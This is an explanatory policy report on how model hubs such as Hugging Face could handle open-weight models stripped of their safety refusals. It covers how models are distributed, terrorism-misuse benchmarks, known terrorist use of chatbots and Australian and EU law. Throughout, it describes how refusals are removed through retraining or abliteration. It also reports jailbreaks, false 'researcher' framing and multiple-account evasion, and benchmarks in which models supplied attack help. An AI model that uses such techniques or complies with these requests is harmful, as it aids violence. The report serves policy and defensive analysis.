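# How open-model hubs can govern models whose safety refusals have been removed

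## How modified models reach users through model hubs

A model hub is a website where anyone can upload, find and download AI models. On the largest, Hugging Face, people publish models that others copy, adapt and republish, much as programmers do with code on GitHub. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Several thousand of those models are versions that third parties have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Hubs have to decide what to do about these versions, and the hard question is whether they can act against terrorist use of them without closing off the open release of models in general.

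### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it responds to a prompt. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and takes requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with a suitable computer can run, study and change the model. "Open-weight" is a less demanding term than "open source". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences.

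There are good reasons to publish model weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues describe how groups without that money can adapt a published model to a minority language or to legal drafting. People can also run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. Bengio and colleagues also estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability.

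Once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the hub can recall their copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace the copies people had already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from a hub puts a significant barrier in front of many casual users, while a motivated person can still get a copy from someone who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

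### Refusal training and its removal

Developers train a model on examples of when and how to decline a request. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that models refuse innocent ones. People also get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the model, such as a request written as a poem.

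A stripped model is one whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed from the weights. Anyone who loads it gets answers to harmful requests without needing a jailbreak, which tricks a model but leaves its weights unchanged. One way to strip a model is to retrain it on new examples until its behaviour shifts. Another is abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), which edits the weights directly to weaken the internal processing that produces refusals, and needs far less data and computing power. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a job that once needed a senior specialist can now be done on a laptop costing about $400.

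An abliterated model has roughly the knowledge of its base model, the published model it was made from, so its danger depends heavily on what the base model learned. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it was ineffective. Retraining, unlike abliteration, can add knowledge as well as remove refusals, so the base model is a poorer guide to how dangerous a retrained model is.

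Besides refusal training, closed services filter prompts and answers, check who their customers are and watch for misuse. A developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues note that disabling them is trivial for a user who has a copy of the model.

Some people who want a model with its safety refusals removed do not intend harm. The creator of a popular abliteration tool objects on principle to a few large companies deciding what a model may say. Security researchers use these models, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. A blanket ban would also hinder these uses.

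### The parts of a hub

The basic unit of a hub is the repository, a folder of files that belongs to one account or to an organisation, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* defines as a group of accounts that manage repositories together. A model repository holds the weight files, usually a small configuration file describing the model's architecture, and a model card, a page where the uploader explains what the model is for and what its limitations are.

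The card begins with a block of structured labels. One gives the licence. Tags give details such as the language or file format, and many stripped models are tagged "uncensored". Another label names the base model, and Hugging Face uses this label to draw a family tree linking each model to its derivatives, the models that others have made from it by retraining, editing, merging or compression.

The uploader supplies most of this information and can leave much of it blank. The displayed lineage, the record of which model descends from which, therefore depends largely on what the uploader reports. This greatly affects counts of a model's derivatives. In its spring review of the site, Hugging Face (2026) found more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

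Gating makes users log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download a model. On Hugging Face, the uploader normally decides whether to gate a repository, chooses between automatic and manual approval, and receives the username and email address of each person who applies. Most repositories are not gated, so anyone can download from them without an account.

The download count on every model page measures file requests rather than people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub's servers count requests for particular files, by default the configuration file, so that a model split into twenty pieces does not register as twenty downloads. They count a request for a file's header in the same way as a request for the file itself. For GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file for use on ordinary computers, they count every file, so someone who copies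 a whole repository with eight compressed versions adds eight downloads. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the figures are "not deduplicated by user". The counter can also miss downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader complained that downloads made in two common ways were not included in the total.

Hugging Face holds more detailed data on downloads than its public count shows. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, it groups all the dataset files that one internet address fetches within five minutes, so its servers must process the address behind each request. It also sells some publishers an anonymised log of individual requests for their own models. Outsiders don't get these logs. They can search for stripped models only because Hugging Face publishes data about models and community activity and lets researchers query it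 by program.

Each repository page also has a report button that visitors can use to alert the hub's staff. On a site with 3 million models, staff depend on these reports or on automated searches. But visitors' attention is very uneven. By Hugging Face's count, about half of all models have fewer than 200 total downloads each, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

### The main hubs and the ownership of Hugging Face

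Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, including language, image and robotics models. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, mainly hosts code, including tools for modifying models. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, is the best-known Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. Civitai specialises in image-generation models and the small add-on files that change their style or subject. Ollama is a program that downloads models from its own public registry and runs them on the user's computer.

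On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips and already an investor in Hugging Face, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the sale had not closed and still needed regulatory clearance. It is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing cited by Fortune (2026). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals.

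The sale matters for models whose safety refusals have been removed because the owner of a hub sets its rules. Huang promised that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia hardware. He said Nvidia's engineers could help improve safety, among other things, but did not mention modified models. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models to the site, so after the sale it would both run the hub and publish many of the base models on it.

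### One model's path from developer to application

Suppose a developer releases Plover, an open-weight language model with eight billion weights. (Plover and all the people who handle it here are invented.) The developer uploads the weights, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, to a Hugging Face repository with a model card and a licence, and does not gate access. Hugging Face can inspect every file, has a record of the account that uploaded them, and can log each download request, but it cannot see what people do with the files on their own machines.

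One of the people who download Plover is a producer, an account holder who removes models' refusals. The download looks like thousands of others. The producer removes Plover's refusals on a private or rented machine, where Hugging Face cannot see the work. Hugging Face can learn of the result only if the producer uploads it, which happens a day later. The new repository has "abliterated" in its name, Plover in the base-model field and "uncensored" among its tags.

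Producers have a reason to label stripped models openly, since users find them by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". Casper and colleagues link to Hugging Face searches for those two words to support their statement that thousands of such text models exist. The hub also has the most evidence at this stage, when the producer publishes the model. It has the producer's account and description of the model, and it holds both the original and altered weights at full precision, so it could compare them number by number. If the producer published on ModelScope instead, Hugging Face would have only the record of an ordinary download.

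The stripped Plover is 16 gigabytes, which is too large for many home computers. A redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models, downloads it and compresses it to between 4 and 5 gigabytes by storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. This quantized copy behaves much like the full version, although compression has rounded nearly all its weights. The redistributor uploads several such copies, at different sizes, to a new repository.

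Hugging Face can inspect these files too, but they are harder to trace to the producer. No weight file in the new repository matches the producer's byte for byte, and the model card may credit the producer, name only the original Plover, or omit the origin. Each repository also has its own download count. If 10,000 people download the quantized copy, the redistributor's count rises by at least 10,000, while the producer's may have risen by only one.

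Independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Hugging Face says individuals and small collectives who compress, adapt and redistribute base models steer "a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". Most of their work doesn't involve removing refusals, but an account that repackages hundreds of models may, without examining it, pass on one whose refusals have been removed.

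Next, someone copies the compressed Plover into Ollama's registry. Ollama's servers then supply everyone who downloads it there, and Hugging Face has no record of those downloads. Some users instead use the Ollama program to download the model directly from the Hugging Face repository, and Hugging Face logs those requests.

By this stage four parties, possibly in four countries, have handled Plover. Casper and colleagues observe that such chains of modification and redistribution make it hard to determine who is accountable for harm. The developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The producer removed the refusals but may never have met a user, and the redistributor and the registry only passed the files along.

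Finally, an application loads the file. It might be a chat program on a student's laptop or a tool a small firm has built for its staff. The model runs without an internet connection, as WYSU points out, and neither its developer nor the hub can monitor what people ask it. Hugging Face receives the same download request from someone drafting a thriller as from someone planning an attack, and no request at all if they got the file from another source. A hub that wants to act against terrorist misuse therefore has to work from the files, labels, accounts and download requests it holds, or from evidence that others bring to it.

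The one exception is applications hosted on Hugging Face itself. There are about a million, and many run models on the hub's own servers. If someone builds a public chat page there around the stripped Plover, Hugging Face controls the machines running the model and can shut the page down for every user at once, much as the provider of a closed model could.

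## What removing refusals adds to terrorist misuse

A model whose refusals have been removed adds to the danger of terrorism only if it gives a would-be attacker something that search engines, old manuals and ordinary chatbots would not, or gives it faster or more reliably. Ordinary chatbots already sometimes help when they should refuse. A hub that wants to restrict these models because of terrorism first needs to know what they add, but most of the research measures only how often a model answers a harmful request.

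### How often models comply

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to test models on requests a terrorist might make. Its staff listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, although its press release for the pilot, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives the number as 151. The pilot covered 26 of these misuses. The testers put questions in English to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They asked each question only once, with no jailbreak or follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more help from the same models.

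In some prompts the testers stated an intention to cause harm, in some they gave no reason, and in some they claimed to be researchers. The models complied with 17% of requests with a harmful purpose and 42% of those with a research purpose, though the technical content was identical. Across all prompts, the models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

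Third parties had removed the refusals from two of the 27 models and put them on mainstream hubs. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. Each model received only about 90 prompts, so the difference is about ten answers.

The 17% and 42% averages appear to include the two stripped models. If they do, and if those two complied equally often whatever the user's stated purpose, the other 25 models helped users who admitted planning violence about 11% of the time and users who claimed to be researchers about 38% of the time. A stripped model would then help the first group almost nine times as often as an ordinary model, and the second group two and a half times as often. An attacker could therefore get much of what a stripped model offers by lying to an ordinary one about their purpose.

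The gain also depends on the subject. Models with their refusals intact declined about 80% of requests about explosives, the highest rate for any subject, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding discovery). Removing refusals therefore changes a model's answers much more on explosives than on operational security, where most models were already helping.

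Tech Against Terrorism ranked two Mistral models with their refusals intact at the bottom, alongside the two stripped ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. A hub that removed every stripped model would still offer unaltered models with weak safety training.

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism released results from a second, larger run covering more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Three in five models failed, including every abliterated one. A pass or fail result is little help in measuring how much difference abliteration makes, because a model fails whether it scores 89 or 3.

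According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 97, but only about 3 after someone removed its refusals through abliteration. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that the altered version gave specifics on financing terrorism, carrying out attacks and promoting radical ideologies, where the original had refused. The two versions differ only in the abliteration, so it must account for the drop. But Llama started near the top of the scale, and a model that started at 50 could not have fallen nearly so far.

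The best-documented test of models whose refusals have been removed covered general harms such as fraud, election disinformation and criminal instruction, and did not focus on terrorism. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and modified models with 80.0%. One unmodified model, a version of Qwen retrained by DeepSeek, complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. GPT-5 classified the responses, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with a human reader 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied.

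Sokhansanj found the modified models by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". Models with that label may still refuse some requests, which may explain why the average is below the pilot's 89% and 100%. As in the pilot, compliance rose most on the subjects that the original models refused most. On harmful instructions, it went from almost zero to more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. A stripped model small enough for a home computer can therefore comply as often as a much larger one, though it will usually contain less knowledge.

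All these tests compare stripped models with ordinary models, but an attacker can choose whichever ordinary chatbot refuses least. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes tests in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as people planning violence. Eight of ten leading chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in all of them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four well-known chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, says the testers used them to create viable attack plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) identifies the four as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

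These tests used different prompts and standards, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the benchmark's. They do show that an attacker may not need a stripped model to get an answer. However, the companies behind the chatbots can tighten refusals, keep logs and close accounts after a bad result, which nobody can do for a stripped model running on someone's laptop.

### Whether the answers are any use

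A model can agree to help and then give instructions that do not work. Compliance rates measure only how often a model agrees, so one that confidently describes an impossible device counts as fully compliant. The relevant measure for an attack is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources, and wrong instructions give none.

The pilot tried to measure uplift directly. According to Adam Hadley, executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, an automated agent ran the equivalent web searches for a given prompt and gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. Graders compared the model's answer with that collection and scored the difference. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, they also had to judge whether the answer was accurate.

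About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went further than public sources, and nine of them produced accurate, practical instructions. Only two of the 27 models had their refusals removed, so at least 13 of the 15, and at least seven of the nine, gave these dangerous answers with their refusals in place.

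A count of models that gave "at least one" such answer doesn't measure how often each model gave them, and a stripped model may well do so far more often. That would matter to an attacker, who needs reliable help more than an occasional answer. But on this evidence, stripping provides more of an existing kind of help rather than a new kind, because an abliterated model has roughly the same knowledge as its base model.

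The method has weak points. If the automated searcher misses a good public source, the model looks more helpful than it is. A grader also has to decide what "a competent person" would have found, but someone who searches badly gains more from a chatbot than someone who searches well. Most importantly, the graders assessed only text, not whether people with the text would get further with a task than people with a search engine, which is what a hub would most want to know.

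Stripping refusals can also make a model worse. Hadley accepts that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently, and that removing refusals from the very largest models has uncertain results. In Sokhansanj's tests, the unmodified models produced no errors or gibberish. Of the modified models' responses, 0.6% were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as repeated words or meaningless symbols. These small percentages cover only obvious failures. Sokhansanj graded compliance, not correctness, so a fluent answer containing a mistake would have counted as a success, and a beginner might not notice the mistake either.

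The risk from encouragement is harder to assess. Samuel Hunter, the NCITE researcher, told NPR that these models' ability to egg a user on is more worrying. He described a "bubbly persona" that praises the idea of building a bomb, and imagined its effect on someone with no other social contact. That effect doesn't depend on accurate information, so a comparison with web search would not measure it. The evidence is thin, though, because Hunter was describing demonstrations, and ordinary chatbots can also flatter people, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

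### What terrorists are known to have used

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which someone used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. These links do not mean that the attackers would have failed without AI. Some of the cases may not be terrorism, because "mass violence" includes attacks with no political aim.

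Tech Against Terrorism does not say how many of these people used an open-weight model with its refusals removed and how many used an ordinary chatbot. Its tracker is therefore evidence that attackers use AI, but not that they use the models a hub would restrict.

The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. Its two main factions are Islamic State West Africa Province and a rival group known as JAS. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. The former members said both factions used AI for help with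 weapons, for planning and for reviewing missions. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, quotes Juelich's finding that the groups had specialised units and internal training for using AI.

The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, none of which is a stripped model. They said they got round the safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts (Small Wars Journal, 2026). People open multiple accounts to get round company bans, so at least some of this use was of hosted services. DeepSeek and Meta do publish weights, and a member could in principle have run one of their models privately, but a fighter with a phone would find a hosted service easier to use.

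One reason for caution is that former members can describe only what the groups did before they left. NPR reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Groups that had little chance to pick up such models in 2024 might use them now.

Supporters of extremist groups have also been using ordinary chatbots. The German broadcaster DW cites researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who saw Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremists in messaging channels swapping prompts, working out together how to get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who had switched to models without refusals would not need to do any of this.

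There is very little direct evidence of terrorists using models whose refusals have been removed. NPR reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on a named building. This is one person's claim, and it doesn't establish which model the user had or whether it came from a hub. In its October report, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to The Express Tribune.

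The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. When an attacker has used ChatGPT, the company holds records that police can request. A model run on a laptop leaves no such records, so investigators would have to find the laptop, recognise the model file and realise that someone had altered it. Even then, a press report might describe it only as "AI". Known cases will therefore under-represent models whose refusals have been removed, though nobody can say by how much.

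### The dispute over how much terrorists would gain

Three terrorism researchers, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, make the sceptical case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026). They start from what a technology lets its users do in practice. According to Hadley's summary, they conclude that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many predicted threats rest on worst-case reasoning, with little demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt.

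Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if terrorists prefer mundane tools, a leading model with its refusals removed is close to ideal for them. Run on private hardware, such a model is accessible, cheap, simple and adaptable. It is also hard to detect, because there is no account, logging or content filter, and no provider who can cut the user off.

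Most of the advantages Hadley lists belong to any open-weight model run at home, whether or not its refusals have been removed. Meta gets no logs from an unaltered Llama either, and the user can try one jailbreak after another without losing an account. Removing the refusals saves that user the trouble of jailbreaking, which helps someone with little patience or skill, but it adds no privacy. Users would still have that privacy if a hub restricted stripped models.

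Leading models are also hard to run on private hardware. A compressed model the size of Plover, with 8 billion weights, runs on an ordinary computer. One with 2.8 trillion weights, a size Hadley discusses, takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Hadley concedes that this is out of reach for an individual at home, but calls it a logistical barrier that would fall as soon as someone offered a stripped leading model as an online service from a permissive country. Customers of such a service would have accounts, and its operator could keep logs, so they would lose some of the secrecy of running a model privately. They would still get a far more capable model than one they could run themselves.

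Hunter and Hughes (2026), in *The AI Threat We're Not Talking About*, point out that companies now advertise abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, and argue that it deserves attention as a more immediate danger than AI-driven extinction. Their case rests largely on what the modified models will say when someone asks how to make a bomb or spread a pathogen. This is good evidence that the models will answer such requests, but it doesn't address the sceptics' question about what terrorists do with these tools.

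Both sides also disagree about what kind of help matters. The familiar objection is that the information was already on the internet, and the creator of a popular abliteration tool told NPR that AI is akin to a search engine. Hadley replies that a chatbot can answer questions a manual leaves open, correct misunderstandings, help choose a target or calm doubts, and that this help adds up over a long conversation. Hadley worries most about people who radicalise alone online, and less about established organisations, which are often slow to adopt new tools.

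This is plausible, and it fits what Hunter says about encouragement. But the pilot used single questions, so it could not detect a cumulative effect. Boko Haram is also a poor test case, since its fighters had comrades, commanders and trainers. Supporting the claim would require evidence from long conversations with isolated people, which the tests so far do not provide.

The case for acting before such evidence arrives depends on whether ordinary chatbots become harder to misuse. Almost everything known about terrorists' use of AI dates from a period when people could often get a chatbot's help by giving a false reason or using a second account. If companies close these loopholes, as the GAO's findings give them reason to do, attackers will have more cause to look for models that never refuse. Hadley notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. Such a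 shift would therefore be slow to appear in court records, and a hub cannot recall the copies people download in the meantime.

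## What the law requires of a model hub

Australia regulates model hubs by name. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, set the rules in its *Online Safety* industry standard for "designated internet services" (2024), which is legally binding and took effect on 22 December 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States apply general laws on websites, terrorism or AI. None of these laws bans a model merely because someone has removed its refusals. But the Australian standard requires a hub to demand a promise from everyone who uploads a model, and the producer of such a model will find that promise hard to keep.

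### What the Australian standard covers

Designated internet services include most websites and apps other than social media and messaging services. A model distribution platform is a designated internet service that lets users upload machine-learning models and has making such models available as one of its purposes. The definition has no minimum size. The standard applies to a hub only so far as people in Australia use it, wherever the hub is based.

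A developer that publishes its own models but does not let others upload theirs is not a model distribution platform. eSafety's guidance, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), places upstream developers in the lowest risk tier, which carries few duties. The hub that hosts the invented model Plover therefore has more duties under the standard than the developer that trained it.

The standard groups pro-terror material with child sexual exploitation material among the most serious kinds of content. To qualify, material must be so extreme that Australia's classification scheme would refuse it a rating. It must also urge or encourage a terrorist act, give instruction on carrying one out, or praise one when there is a substantial risk that the praise might lead someone to commit another. Urging and instruction count even if indirect, but praise must be direct. Material that an expert body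 has already verified as pro-terror also qualifies, and the standard gives Tech Against Terrorism as an example of such a body.

The law makes an exception for material if a reasonable person could see its presence on the service as a contribution to public discussion or debate, or as entertainment or satire. The exception depends on both what the material contains and why it is there. A terrorist's manifesto might qualify when a historian posts it for discussion, but not when a supporter posts the same text to recruit. The exception does not list research, so a researcher would have to show that a posting was part of public discussion.

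A stripped model fits the definition of pro-terror material poorly. Its weights are numbers rather than statements urging or praising terrorism, and it gives instructions only when someone asks for them. One could argue that a model that will explain an attack "indirectly" provides instruction, but then so would an unaltered model that answered the same question. The standard also has separate provisions on models that people use to generate pro-terror material, which would be largely unnecessary if the models themselves counted as such material. A model card containing attack instructions fits the definition better, because anyone can read it on the hub.

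### The duties on terms, misuse and complaints

Section 13 of the standard requires a hub's terms of use to forbid people to use the service for pro-terror material, and to let the hub suspend users, delete material or end the agreement. For every model on the site, the terms must also require the account holder to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone will use it to generate pro-terror or child sexual exploitation material.

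This promise binds both the producer who uploads the stripped Plover and the redistributor who uploads compressed copies. The producer has deliberately removed a safeguard that served this purpose. They might respond that they approve each download by hand, or that the base model never learned anything dangerous. The standard allows for such arguments because whether a measure is appropriate depends on how much it is likely to reduce risk and whether it is proportionate. A producer who advertises a model as willing to answer anything and lets anyone download it has a much weaker defence.

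A hub that becomes aware of a broken promise must enforce its terms "in an appropriate way", even if nobody has misused the model. If the case reaches court, the hub has to produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate. Section 13 is therefore the provision most likely to apply to stripped models, but it is unclear how much a hub must know before it has to act. The word "abliterated" in a repository's name is good evidence that someone removed the refusals, but it doesn't show what other precautions the uploader took.

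Section 15 applies when a hub learns of actual misuse. The hub must remove pro-terror material from the site as soon as practicable, unless police require it to keep the material. It must also close the accounts of people who distribute such material intending harm, or who repeatedly break the terms prohibiting it, and prevent them from opening new ones. The rule for models is looser and requires "appropriate action" if the hub becomes aware that someone has used a model to generate pro-terror material. A note gives limiting access to the model as an example, so the hub could gate the model instead of deleting it.

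A hub will usually learn of such misuse only from police, journalists, researchers or other users. The provision covers use by an account holder or by an end-user in Australia, so it may not apply to a benchmark run in London that got attack instructions from a model, even if its results were published.

The standard also requires hubs to give Australian users a tool for reporting material and complaining about breaches of the standard. Users can report anything generated by a model from the hub, including an answer from a downloaded model running on a laptop. Under section 28, the hub must promptly acknowledge a complaint, investigate it in an appropriate and timely way, and tell the complainant the outcome. It can decline to investigate if it reasonably believes the report is frivolous or in bad faith, but it must tell the complainant that it has declined. The standard gives the uploader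 no right to reasons or an appeal, though the regulator's guidance describes human review and appeals as important where a service relies on automated detection.

Hubs have several smaller duties:

- They must have systems that deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for pro-terror material. The guidance suggests blocking search terms associated with terrorism, showing warnings, and stopping banned users from returning.
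- They must alert the authorities to pro-terror material that they believe is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia.
- When eSafety demands a report, which it can do once a year, they must state how many models they found in breach of their terms on this material, how they found them and what they did.

The standard exempts hubs from some duties that it puts on other services. Hubs do not have to scan for known terrorist material or test the models they host, and they need to assess the risks of their service only if they materially change it. The standard requires testing from generative AI services that can produce the most extreme material, but it excludes hubs from that category even if visitors can run a model on the site. The strictest rules therefore do not apply to applications on a hub's own servers, where the hub has the most control.

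### GitHub's dispute with the regulator

In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub that it considered the site a model distribution platform. eSafety's main concern was child sexual abuse material. Research indicated that people had made such material with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, and eSafety understood that this model, or one substantially the same, was available on GitHub. It also thought that GitHub's terms probably lacked the promise that section 13 requires from uploaders.

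GitHub denied that distributing models was one of its purposes. It said it blocked files larger than 100 mebibytes, whereas models are usually several gigabytes. A separate feature for larger files had limits of between 2 and 5 gibibytes, and few people used it. GitHub said it instead hosted code and documentation, often with links to models stored elsewhere.

On 5 June eSafety rejected each point. It said that distributing models needed to be only "a" purpose of the site, not the main one, and cited GitHub Models, a feature through which developers can use AI models, as evidence that it was one of the site's purposes. The site's suitability for large files was irrelevant, because the definition depends on whether the site allows uploads. Users could also split a model into several files or use the large-file feature. The compressed Plover, at 4 to 5 gigabytes, would fit within that feature's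 highest limit.

GitHub disagreed, replying that GitHub Models was a separate, curated feature to which users could not upload anything. It also argued that it could not detect misuse of models it did not run. It suggested, too, that it met the legal definition of a social media service, because developers follow one another and join discussions. If it is one, the standard might not apply to GitHub at all, because under Australian law a social media service cannot also be a designated internet service.

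eSafety has the stronger case on the two conditions in the definition. The conditions apply to the service as a whole, and they don't require that users can upload the same models the service promotes. Difficulty in detecting misuse doesn't excuse GitHub either, because a platform has to act on a misused model only once it learns of the misuse.

eSafety also made a broader claim, that "models" includes supporting code, scripts and documentation. It relied on the standard's explanatory statement, which describes platforms that offer code and also allow models, and lists "associated content and materials" alongside the models. This supports treating a code-hosting site as a model distribution platform, but it does not make code a model. The point matters for stripped models because GitHub hosts tools for modifying models. If eSafety is right, someone who uploads a tool for removing refusals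 may have to show that they took steps to prevent terrorist use of it, even if they never publish a stripped model.

### Hugging Face's new terms and the penalties

Hugging Face changed its terms in 2025 after eSafety raised concerns about its compliance. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk of people misusing their uploaded models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The examples in eSafety's announcement were all of sexual exploitation, including Australians who had downloaded models from hubs and used them to depict real children. The new terms also cover pro-terror material because the standard treats the two kinds of material together.

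If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act appropriately, eSafety can ask a court for a penalty of up to A$54.6 million for each contravention. The maximum is 30,000 penalty units, multiplied by five for a company. A unit has been worth A$364 since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). At the previous value of A$330, the maximum was A$49.5 million.

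A hub is unlikely to face a large fine for missing one model. According to its guidance, eSafety generally pursues systemic failures and often starts with an informal request or a warning. It can also accept a binding undertaking or seek an injunction. A hub that ignored repeated reports about many models would be at much greater risk of a large fine.

These rules will probably last only until late 2027. Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Act takes effect in a year and replaces the existing codes of conduct. The September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Department of Infrastructure, 2026), would also have repealed the industry standards. The Act's maximum fine is 5% of a company's global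 turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. *Australia passes online safety law* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the opposition leader has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election.

The September draft would have put a general duty on online services to ensure a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), published in May, had proposed applying the duty to every kind of service that the Online Safety Act already covers. These include designated internet services, the category that hubs fall under. Under the draft, a hub would have to assess its risks in writing at least once a year. Its obligations would depend on what it knew or ought to have known, the likely harm, and how much preventing that harm would cost and affect privacy. A hub could therefore be at fault for ignoring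 a foreseeable terrorist use of stripped models before anyone had reported such a use.

The draft also changed the terrorism categories. It covered support for listed terrorist organisations and any praise of a terrorist act, even if there was no substantial risk that the praise would lead to another such act. Its list of seriously harmful material had no exception for public debate.

### The European Union

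Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a hub is a hosting service, because it stores files for its users. It is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. Authorities cannot require it to monitor everything users upload. The hub must let anyone notify it of illegal content, and a notice counts as knowledge if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis.

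The Act relies on other European and national laws to define what is illegal. A notice stating only that someone has removed a model's refusals would therefore not oblige a hub to act, unless one of those laws prohibited the model. The Act matters more when a hub removes stripped models under its own terms. The hub must give the uploader a statement of reasons, and all but small platforms must give the uploader at least six months to appeal internally for free. Software alone may not decide the appeal. The uploader can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. If a hub removed several thousand abliterated models, it would have to give reasons to every producer and redistributor affected. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

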